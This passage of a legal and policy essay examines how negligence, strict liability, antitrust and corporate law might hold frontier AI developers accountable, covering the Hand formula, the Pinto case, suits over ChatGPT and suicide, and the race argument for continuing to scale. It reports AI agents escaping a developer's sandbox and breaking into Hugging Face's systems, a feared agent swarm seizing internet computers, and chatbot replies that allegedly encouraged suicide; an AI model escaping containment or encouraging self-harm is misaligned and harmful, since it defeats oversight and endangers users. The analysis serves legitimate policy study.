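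In practice, judges seldom ask jurors to do this calculation. Jurors consider what a reasonably careful company would have done, weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it without putting figures on them. The formula is most useful where the answer doesn't depend on a precise figure. A $1 million precaution against the same $10 billion loss is worth taking if it cuts the yearly risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. A system for quickly stopping a misbehaving agent might cost that little. OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop one in September and later built a system that does it within 35 seconds, but it has not said what the system cost.

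Claimants can also use probabilities that developers measure. No one knows how likely a catastrophe is, but a developer can count how many of every thousand test runs end with an agent outside its sandbox and check whether a repair lowers the number. American courts generally do not let a claimant use a later repair to prove earlier carelessness, because that might discourage companies from making repairs. The claimant can still use the repair to show that a fix was possible, if the company denies that.

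The formula is much less helpful to someone who thinks the developer should not have trained the model at all. The burden is then everything the developer and the public would lose by waiting. If a year's delay costs $20 billion, preventing a $10 billion loss could not justify it, even if the loss were otherwise certain. For a possible loss of $1 trillion, the delay would have to cut the probability by more than two percentage points, and the claimant would have to prove that. Courts also rarely use negligence law this way. They examine how carefully a company ran its business, and usually let the company decide whether to be in that business and on what scale. The economist Steven Shavell, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, considers strict liability better for controlling the amount of a risky activity. Scaling is partly a choice about amount, which helps explain why many people who want AI development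 to slow down prefer strict liability.

Negligence law also covers physical injury and property damage more readily than purely financial or emotional harm, which it covers only in narrow circumstances even when a company has been careless. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer carelessly supplies an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer, and the customer has no negligence claim. Hugging Face could also struggle to recover the cost of investigating and cleaning up after the July attack, unless a court treated its compromised systems as damaged property. Ramakrishnan proposes requiring developers to take care that their models do not behave in ways closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing, even if the resulting harm is financial or emotional. This would probably cover the attack, since a person who breaks into a company's computers commits a crime.

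### Industry custom

A developer accused of carelessness may still be liable even if its competitors do the same. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's decisions. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio receiver. Other tugs on the same route heard the weather forecast and took shelter. The owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios, but Hand held them liable. Radios were cheap and reliable, and he thought that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. He wrote that courts must have the final say on what is reasonable.

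Industry custom still counts as evidence, but it helps claimants more than defendants. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts usually treat failure to meet an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Compliance with regulations is usually necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability.

Custom in frontier AI deserves scepticism because a handful of companies set it while competing to release stronger models, and each can point to the others. Even if every developer had trained its agents with some route to the internet before July 2026, a jury could still have found the practice careless. Since October OpenAI has trained its frontier models without an internet connection. A claimant suing a different developer could cite this to show that the precaution is practical, because the rule against using later improvements as evidence generally protects only the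 company that made them.

Courts largely let the medical profession's own customs define careful treatment, which is an exception to their usual approach. Ramakrishnan notes that some scholars have suggested a professional standard for AI developers, modelled on medicine. That could require more care from developers if their profession were independent and had settled knowledge of what works. At present, it would let a few competing companies define what counts as careful.

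### The Ford Pinto

The case of the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, is useful but less simple than the account people often give, in which the company put a price on human lives and decided it was cheaper to let customers burn.

In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a Californian motorway and another car hit it from behind. The fuel tank ruptured and the car caught fire, killing the driver, Lily Gray, and severely burning her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge reduced the punitive award to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the result in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). The court found ample evidence that Ford's own crash tests had shown the tank to be vulnerable, that repairs would have cost a few dollars per car, and that managers went ahead without them. One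 internal document recommended delaying a protective fix until 1976 to save $20.9 million.

The famous memo was a different document, which Ford sent to the federal car safety regulator in 1973. It compared the cost of a proposed rule, $11 a vehicle or a total of $137 million, with the benefit of preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles, which it valued at $49.5 million. The memo covered all American cars and light trucks, and it dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers, whereas the Pinto's weakness was in rear-end collisions. It did not estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits, and its value of about $200,000 per life came from the regulator. The magazine *Mother Jones* publicized the memo in 1977, but the *Grimshaw* jury never saw it, as the law professor Gary Schwartz explained in a 1991 article on the myth of the case. In 1980, an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless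 homicide over three other deaths.

The memo's calculation follows the Hand formula, and its result depends heavily on the values used. American regulators now value a life at more than $10 million. At that figure, the 180 deaths alone would outweigh the cost of the rule, even adjusted for inflation.

Negligence law expects a company to weigh costs against risks, but jurors may dislike seeing the calculation. In a 2000 study by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, mock jurors tended to punish companies more heavily for having analysed the risk. A developer's safety case could get the same reception after a disaster, since it has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The evidence in *Grimshaw* suggests a fairer test, which is whether the company knew of a specific defect and put off a cheap remedy. Ford did both, and it knew of the defect from its own tests.

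### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability already applies to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals. Courts decide which activities qualify with help from the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The *Second Restatement* (1977) lists six factors:

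- how high the risk is;
- how serious the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how common the activity is;
- whether the place is suitable;
- whether the activity's value to the community outweighs its danger.

The *Third Restatement* (2010) replaces the list with two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

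Gabriel Weil argues that training and deploying the most advanced AI systems qualifies as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. Only a few companies build such systems, and a serious risk remains even with reasonable care because nobody yet knows how to make them reliably do what their developers intend. Under strict liability, victims would not have to identify the precaution that a developer missed. Developers would have reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require, and to scale back the activity if it doesn't earn enough to cover the cost of its accidents. Weil also proposes punitive damages to address harms too large for any company to pay for. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought it conceivable that frontier development would qualify, but noted that courts are reluctant to add to the list of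 abnormally dangerous activities.

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that AI produces large benefits developers are not paid for, so making them pay for all the harm would discourage useful work. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet, and it seems wrong to charge the developer for the theft. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a common medicine, it would make its model refuse to discuss doses at all. Weil would have courts charge developers for the harm and governments subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help, because the developer would still save money by making the model refuse each risky question.

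A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. An ability to attack power grids might qualify, but it is hard to say whether an ability to find flaws in software would, since defenders need it too. The answer depends on how much danger the ability creates and how good the reasons are for releasing it, which is roughly what a court would consider under negligence. Courts have also generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous goods, such as guns, strictly liable for what buyers do with them. As more companies build models with these abilities, it will be harder to argue that the activity is uncommon.

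These objections are strong for released models, but most are much weaker for models in training. If agents escape during a training run, the developer is the one using the dangerous thing, so the rule that protects sellers does not apply. No customers are getting medical advice or programming lessons from the model yet, and strict liability for escapes would not push the developer to make the released version less helpful. Weil's approach is therefore strongest as a rule limited to harm that a model does before release, while it is under the developer's control.

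Even that rule would face difficulty in court. The *Third Restatement* treats some activities, such as running power lines, as common because their effects reach everywhere, even though few companies carry them out. A developer could make the same argument about AI, and a claimant could answer that using AI is common but training frontier models is not.

The second difficulty is that strict liability requires the danger to remain even after reasonable care. OpenAI argues that good containment can make training acceptably safe, and California alleges that the July attack resulted from ordinary failures of security and supervision. If either is right, reasonable care may be enough, and the case for strict liability weakens. But a developer that defends itself this way makes a negligence claim easier after the next escape, because it has said that proper care would have prevented the escape.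 If it says instead that no amount of care could have done so, it comes close to describing an abnormally dangerous activity.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the problem of causation

A claimant who proves carelessness still has to show that it caused the harm. Families suing over deaths linked to ChatGPT are now trying to prove that causal link. Their cases concern products on sale and have little to do with training, but they are the most advanced test of negligence law against a frontier developer.

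Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If true, this is a strong argument under the Hand formula, because the company had already built most of the precaution. Fortune (2025) reported seven more suits that November alleging that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously flattering and manipulative.

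At the end of January 2026, a California judge ordered the coordination of 13 cases against OpenAI, including *Raine* (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026), though other reports say 12. Five of the eight cases described in the request for coordination concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In July, the claimants' lawyers expected the total to reach 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The suits remain undecided, and the parties are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

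In California, the Raines must show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in Adam's death, though not necessarily the only cause. They will generally lose if he would have died anyway. In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI says that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The family says the chatbot also encouraged him and drew him away from people who could have helped. Both accounts could be partly true, since a long series of conversations can contain both good advice and very harmful replies.

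The families have unusually detailed evidence of what ChatGPT wrote. On the morning that 23-year-old Zane Shamblin died, it answered his messages with a farewell and told him "you did good", according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A reply like that, sent shortly before a death, is strong evidence of a failure. The effect of that failure is harder to prove, because nobody can tell from a transcript what Shamblin would have done if the chatbot had ended the conversation or persuaded him to call someone.

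OpenAI can also argue that the user's own act caused the death. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that broke the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the death, with exceptions for defendants who had custody of the person or had caused an uncontrollable impulse. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent a young man's suicide. The families can answer that the counsellors at most failed to help, whereas ChatGPT allegedly made matters worse.

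OpenAI also says that Adam broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. This is a weak defence if the company could foresee that distressed teenagers would do so, though a jury might reduce the damages if it thought Adam was partly at fault. The reason a user gives for asking can matter more. Ramakrishnan imagines a lawyer who truthfully says he is researching AI liability, asks about suicide in hypothetical terms and later uses the answers to end his life. The developer would have had little reason to think he was in danger.

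Other suits raise different versions of the problem. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state case concerns her death and a federal case concerns his, and in April a federal judge refused to pause the federal case until the state case was over, according to Daily Journal (2026). In the case over Adams's death, the intervening act was a crime by someone other than the victim, so the court will have to consider whether OpenAI could have foreseen violence against a third person. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

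In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If she died because she followed the schedule, it would be difficult to blame her own choice, since the chatbot had advised it. Her parents would still need medical evidence that the change in dose caused her death.

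Causation should usually be easier to prove when agents escape from a developer's control. No user's decision came between OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face, and investigators could use the logs to trace what the agents did. It is harder to prove which of OpenAI's decisions caused the break-in. A claimant has to show that a better sandbox would have held, or that a weaker model would not have got out, depending on whether they blame the sandbox or the decision to train such a capable model. Experiments can help test either claim in a way that they cannot in *Raine*, because OpenAI could rerun the same tasks with an older model or a repaired sandbox and count how many agents escape.

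## The argument that one developer's stopping would change nothing

A developer accused of scaling recklessly seldom answers that there is no danger. The usual answer is that the danger would be just as great, or greater, if it stopped alone. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its own position a "calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have companies that care about safety at the front. In steps, the argument is:

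1. Someone will build very powerful AI whatever any one company does.
2. The outcome will be safer if a careful developer is among the leaders.
3. A careful developer that stops alone gives up its influence over the outcome, along with the benefits of its technology.
4. A careful developer is therefore justified in continuing.

People often shorten this argument to "if we don't, someone else will", which is a different claim. If a rival would fill a company's place exactly, the company's staying makes the world neither more dangerous nor safer. If its presence matters enough to make the world safer, the company should also answer for the harm it does.

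### Whether someone else would build it

Five American companies and several Chinese ones are trying to build powerful AI, and none of them could end the effort by leaving. Someone will probably succeed eventually, but it also matters how soon they succeed and how careful they are. If a leading developer's departure delayed the most dangerous systems by six months, researchers would have six more months to learn how to control them.

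The prediction that other companies will keep scaling is true partly because the companies act on it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If five companies each continue because they expect the other four to, all five are right, and together they create the race that each gives as its reason for continuing.

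Employees described the same problem in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

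Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites a rough count in which the letter's signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, with senior researchers over-represented. It also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Soares thought the letter's wording was much too mild. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a modest or an overwhelming chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Developers would reply that closing a bridge does not cause someone to open a worse one beside it, but that if they stopped building AI, a worse developer might take their place.

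### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

A careful developer makes the outcome safer only if it stays careful while it competes. Anthropic is a good test of this because it built its reputation on safety. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. By keeping that commitment, it could have lost its place among the leading developers.

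Anthropic withdrew that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its announcement gave three reasons (Anthropic, 2026). First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

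In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation the race argument is about. Anthropic wrote that a careful developer's pause could make the world less safe in such a race, but acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

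Withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than keeping one that the company expects to break. Still, a promise to pause is mainly useful when pausing would hurt the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The new policy does add a check on decisions to go ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve such decisions, and Anthropic must publish its reasoning and compare its safeguards with its competitors'.

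The best evidence that a careful company can improve others comes from Anthropic's original 2023 policy. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies, and Anthropic says its policy's ideas helped shape laws in California, New York and the EU. But a company that others copy can also lower the standard. If Anthropic says it cannot promise a pause, its rivals have an easy reason not to promise one.

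Critics made a broader attack on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of, among other things, presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and lobbying to weaken safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

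The signers range from Max Tegmark, who has long campaigned on the dangers of AI, to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building it as fast as possible. Their number is therefore better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of agreement about the risk. They accuse the company of weakening its pledges "quietly", but Anthropic announced and explained the February change. They are right that Anthropic is racing, but it has long admitted that it builds a technology it considers dangerous, and it defends this as a "calculated bet". That defense depends on how Anthropic compares with whoever would take its place. The signers do not make this comparison, and Anthropic could be unsafe but still safer than its replacement.

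### What a company loses by stopping

A company can delay one model, or stop training stronger models while it continues to sell and study the ones it has, without giving up all its influence. OpenAI slowed the development of Astra in August and halted its most advanced training again in September, and it is still one of the leaders. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Pachocki, who hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace" until the industry had shared safety standards.

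Those pauses lasted less than four weeks in total. A year's pause would do a company much more harm, because its researchers, customers and investors could all leave. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its November share sale, and few of the buyers can have expected it to stop competing. It is plausible that a company would lose much of its influence by pausing for a long time, but not that it can't slow down at all.

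The argument that stopping would forfeit AI's benefits is weaker, because if others will build powerful AI anyway, they will also supply most of the medicines and other benefits, perhaps a little later. A company can object that stopping would delay these benefits, but not that it would forfeit the whole value of the technology.

### A worked example

Suppose AI developers together create a 10% chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people. If one of them, Cedar, left the industry, the chance would fall to 9.8%.

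Cedar would save an expected 20,000 lives by leaving (0.2% of 10 million), as many as it would save by cutting a risk of 0.2% to zero. Cedar might say that leaving changes almost nothing, since nearly all the danger remains, but the danger that other companies create does not make Cedar's share any smaller.

Cedar's leaving could also raise the risk. It would remove the danger from Cedar's own systems and might relieve some of the pressure on its rivals, but Cedar's customers, staff and computing power could move to less careful companies, and its safety research would end. The table shows two invented sets of effects, in percentage points.

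| Effect of Cedar's exit | Exit lowers the risk | Exit raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar's own systems can no longer cause a disaster | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rivals feel less pressure to hurry | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Customers, staff and computing power go to less careful rivals | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Cedar's safety research and influence end | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Change in the total risk | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Total risk after the exit | 9.8% | 10.3% |

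In the right-hand column, staying saves an expected 30,000 lives. Anyone who counted the 20,000 against Cedar must also count these lives in its favour. Nobody has measured any of these effects for a real company. Cedar's executives probably own shares in it, so they have most reason to overestimate the two effects that favour staying.

Five companies leaving together could reduce the risk far more than the sum of what each would achieve by leaving alone. For five companies like Cedar in the left-hand column, that sum is one percentage point. But if all five stopped together, none would remain to take over the others' customers and staff, and the risk might fall from 10% to 1%. This is a good reason for the companies to want an agreement, and also a reason to doubt that the effect of leaving alone measures a company's whole responsibility.

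### Small shares and replaceable people

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed such cases in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The villagers go just as hungry, but now each bandit can say that nobody will notice one missing bean. Glover counted each bandit's contribution as a fraction of the harm, even if no one could perceive it, and the same reasoning applies to Cedar's 0.2 points.

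This doesn't answer the claim that another developer would replace the one that stopped. If every bandit had a cousin waiting to take his place, the villagers would gain nothing when one stayed at home. Glover, who judged actions largely by their consequences, took the replacement defence more seriously, but he pointed out that people who rely on it tend to forget side effects, such as the example they set. A leading developer that stopped because it judged its next model too dangerous would give legislators and other companies' employees strong evidence that the danger was real.

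Christopher Kutz does not think responsibility depends on making a difference. In *Complicity* (2000), he considers the 1945 bombing of Dresden, which involved so many aircraft that a single crew hardly affected the result. Kutz holds the crews accountable because they intentionally took part in the collective attack. By the same reasoning, an engineer who helps a company carry out a reckless training run shares responsibility for it, even if someone else would have taken the job.

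Kutz's principle applies less easily to rival companies. The bomber crews worked together, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to beat each other and say they would prefer a slower race. Kutz argues for a weaker kind of accountability when people contribute to a harm without a common plan, as with pollution. The AI race seems closer to that case, and this weaker accountability can include a duty to help end the harmful practice as well as blame for joining it.

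### Justification, excuse and compensation

A justification shows that an act was right, or at least permissible, while an excuse concedes that it was wrong but gives a reason to blame the person less, or not at all. For example, an ambulance driver who carefully runs a red light to save a patient is justified, whereas a driver who runs one during a first, unforeseeable seizure has an excuse.

In its policy, Anthropic offers a justification for continuing to scale, claiming that this can be safer than stopping. The July statement's appeal to "intense competitive pressure" sounds more like an excuse. If the race justifies scaling, there is nothing to punish and no reason to make a careful developer stop. But if the race only excuses scaling, the developer should still stop, and there may be good reason to require that by law.

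A developer can use this justification only if it is more careful than whoever would replace it, and the five American companies cannot all be more careful than one another. The justification also covers only the decision to stay in the race, not the decision to leave out a cheap safeguard that would hardly slow the company down. The fact that competitors leave it out too is a poor defence. A court held the owners of the tugs without radios liable even though radios were not standard on tugs at the time.

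Competition is a weak excuse for continuing to scale. Criminal law recognises duress, but generally only when someone threatens violence that a reasonable person could not have resisted, and losing customers does not qualify. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state laws, also denies the defence to people who recklessly put themselves in a position where duress was likely. The developers chose to enter the AI race, and some were already warning about its dangers. A judge might still consider the competitive pressure when setting a penalty.

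Someone who acts justifiably can still owe compensation for the harm they cause. In November 1905 a storm struck while a steamship was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota. The crew kept the ship tied up, and the wind threw it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the state's supreme court found that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay, because it had saved its ship at the dock owner's expense. There is a similar argument for making a developer pay when it goes ahead for good reasons and harms someone who had no part in the decision.

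Existing law might not go that far. The shipowner lost because its crew deliberately kept the ship against the dock. An agent's escape is usually an accident, and a developer that took proper precautions would not be negligent. People who want careful developers to continue therefore have a reason to support strict liability. Without it, a hospital whose records an agent destroys would bear the loss from a choice that the developer defends as good for everyone.

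A developer cannot avoid paying for harm its model has already done by arguing that a rival's model would have done something similar later, just as a thief cannot keep a stolen car by arguing that another thief was waiting to take it.

### Amodei's call for a joint slowdown

If no company can slow down alone, the obvious remedy is for companies to slow down together. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted a mechanism for leading developers and governments to coordinate a slowdown. On 3 September, five sponsors of state AI safety laws called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let outsiders verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

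Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for a slowdown. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei feared a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could, within 6 to 12 months, take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the proposals described in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), leading companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would help them do so and would also seek agreements with authoritarian governments. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be the hardest to agree on.

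The rivals replied the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace development. Elon Musk, whose company supplies Anthropic with computing power, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya was more suspicious and wrote that Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

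Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whatever other developers did, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. The proposed limits on speed, however, depended on agreement. Yet Amodei wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He was writing about countries, but if the same is true of companies, one that slowed down modestly would lose less advantage than the race argument assumes. Amodei's essay also makes the present pace harder to defend, because he thinks it is too dangerous and his only remaining reason to keep it is his rivals' conduct.

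### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow development, making subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent other subscribers nationwide. According to AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they cite the executives' posts of 12 September and argue that coordination began with the July statement. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law.

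Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. The subscribers first have to prove an agreement existed. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), similar behavior by rivals is not enough, and several executives who publicly praise the same essay could simply share an opinion. The subscribers also have to show harm, which is difficult if the companies have kept releasing better models.

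If there was an agreement, safety might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had already chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception. Companies can often cooperate on technical safety standards, but a bare agreement to improve their products more slowly looks much more like the engineers' ban.

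The five state legislators therefore asked the companies to do something that may be illegal, and their request gives the companies no legal protection. Amodei recognised the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover some safety discussions. Altman thought companies could begin some of the work without one. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

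The risk of such lawsuits gives developers a real reason to be cautious about a private pact, but it does not justify avoiding slowing down alone, which the subscribers accept is lawful, or asking for a law that would bind them all.

### A law binding every developer

Suppose Congress required every developer in the United States to show that its containment worked before training a stronger model. This would be much milder than the proposed ban on superintelligence, but it would remove most of the race argument among American companies. A company that paused to repair its containment would no longer lose ground to a domestic rival that skipped that work, and companies that paused to comply with the law would not be conspiring with each other. A company that broke the law could hardly claim that competition had forced it to, since the law would bind its competitors too.

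Foreign developers would remain, so the same argument would apply to countries instead of companies. American caution might let China take the lead, and a US law could not recall model weights that people had already downloaded. The risk of losing the lead depends on how far behind Chinese developers are and how long the required checks take. A three-month check would make little strategic difference if the lead is a year, but it could erase a lead of three months. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, proposed both blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China and passing a national law that would let the government test frontier models and block unsafe ones.

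A company that says only collective action can solve the problem has a particular duty to help bring that action about. Anthropic's record is mixed. In October someone leaked a draft federal safety bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who explained that the draft left out some of Anthropic's aims, partly because ideas such as Amodei's on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. That explanation is reasonable a month after the essay, but it will become less convincing if later drafts also omit those ideas. And if the Center for AI Safety is right that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, the company helped preserve the conditions it uses to justify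 continuing to scale.

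## Firms, executives and models: who should answer

A court or legislature responding to a developer's conduct has several possible targets. The company is the usual one, because it owns the system and has most of the money. Its directors, who oversee it, and its officers, who run it day to day, are sometimes personally liable as well. Investors normally lose no more than they paid for their shares, a rule called limited liability.

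A response can also target the technology. The model is the trained system, while a service such as ChatGPT is the product people use, and the model behind it may change from year to year. Copies of the model weights need separate attention because a copy outside the company can still be run whatever happens to the company or its service.

Recent state lawsuits against OpenAI differ on whether they name an executive. *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the California Attorney General's complaint over the July attack, names the foundation, the business it controls and 100 unidentified defendants, but no executive. In June, the Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) named Sam Altman alongside the OpenAI companies. No state had sued Altman before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues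 OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026).

### Whether the firm and the product survive

Ending a company does not necessarily end its product, and a company can outlive a product that it had to give up.

| | The product stays on sale | The product disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The firm survives | Meta still runs Instagram after the verdicts and settlement of 2026 | Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because of heart risks, and is still a large drug company |
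| The firm ends | Purdue Pharma closed in 2026, but a successor sells its opioid painkiller OxyContin | Theranos dissolved in 2018, and its unreliable blood tests went with it |

Removing the product makes sense when the product is the main danger. The asbestos maker Johns-Manville, for example, went through bankruptcy and carried on without asbestos. Removing the firm makes more sense when the product is useful but its owners or managers have shown they can't be trusted with it.

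If an AI developer went bankrupt, its models could easily stay in use. The weights would be among its most valuable assets, and a bankruptcy court would normally want to sell them to pay creditors. The buyer might have the model running again within days, perhaps with fewer safety staff. But a response aimed only at the model might not affect scaling at all, because a developer that retires a harmful model can use what it learned to train a stronger one.

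### Purdue Pharma

Purdue Pharma, which the Sackler family owned, began selling OxyContin in 1996. In 2007 an affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, pleaded guilty to marketing the drug, with intent to defraud or mislead, as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. Judge James Jones wrote in *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc* that the company admitted its sales representatives had told some health care providers that the drug was hard to extract for injection, even though its own study had shown that a drug abuser could extract about 68% of it from a crushed 10 mg tablet.

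The company agreed to pay about $600 million, of which only $500,000 was a criminal fine, the legal maximum. Three executives pleaded guilty to a lesser offence and agreed to pay $34.5 million between them. Prosecutors did not charge them with knowing about the deception. Under a rule that the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Park* (1975), an executive can be guilty of a food or drug offence simply for having had the authority to prevent it. Judge Jones considered prison a close question but decided against it because the government had not proved that the three knew about the deception.

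When a reporter asked why Purdue Frederick had pleaded guilty and not Purdue Pharma, the company's spokesman would say only that the two were "independent, associated companies", according to Common Dreams' *Big Pharma Commits Crime, Doesn't Do Time* (2007). A likely reason for the choice is that a conviction can exclude a drug company from federal health programmes, and Purdue Pharma needed their business.

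The punishment did not keep Purdue from breaking the law again. In November 2020 Purdue Pharma itself pleaded guilty to three felonies. According to the US Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, the company had marketed opioids to hundreds of prescribers it had good reason to suspect of prescribing them without a medical purpose, misled the federal drug agency and paid kickbacks. This went on from 2007, the year of the first guilty plea, until 2017. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Supreme Court Reverses Purdue* reports that the owners' share of the company's revenue rose from about 15% in earlier years to about 70% a year after 2007, and that they received about $11 billion in all.

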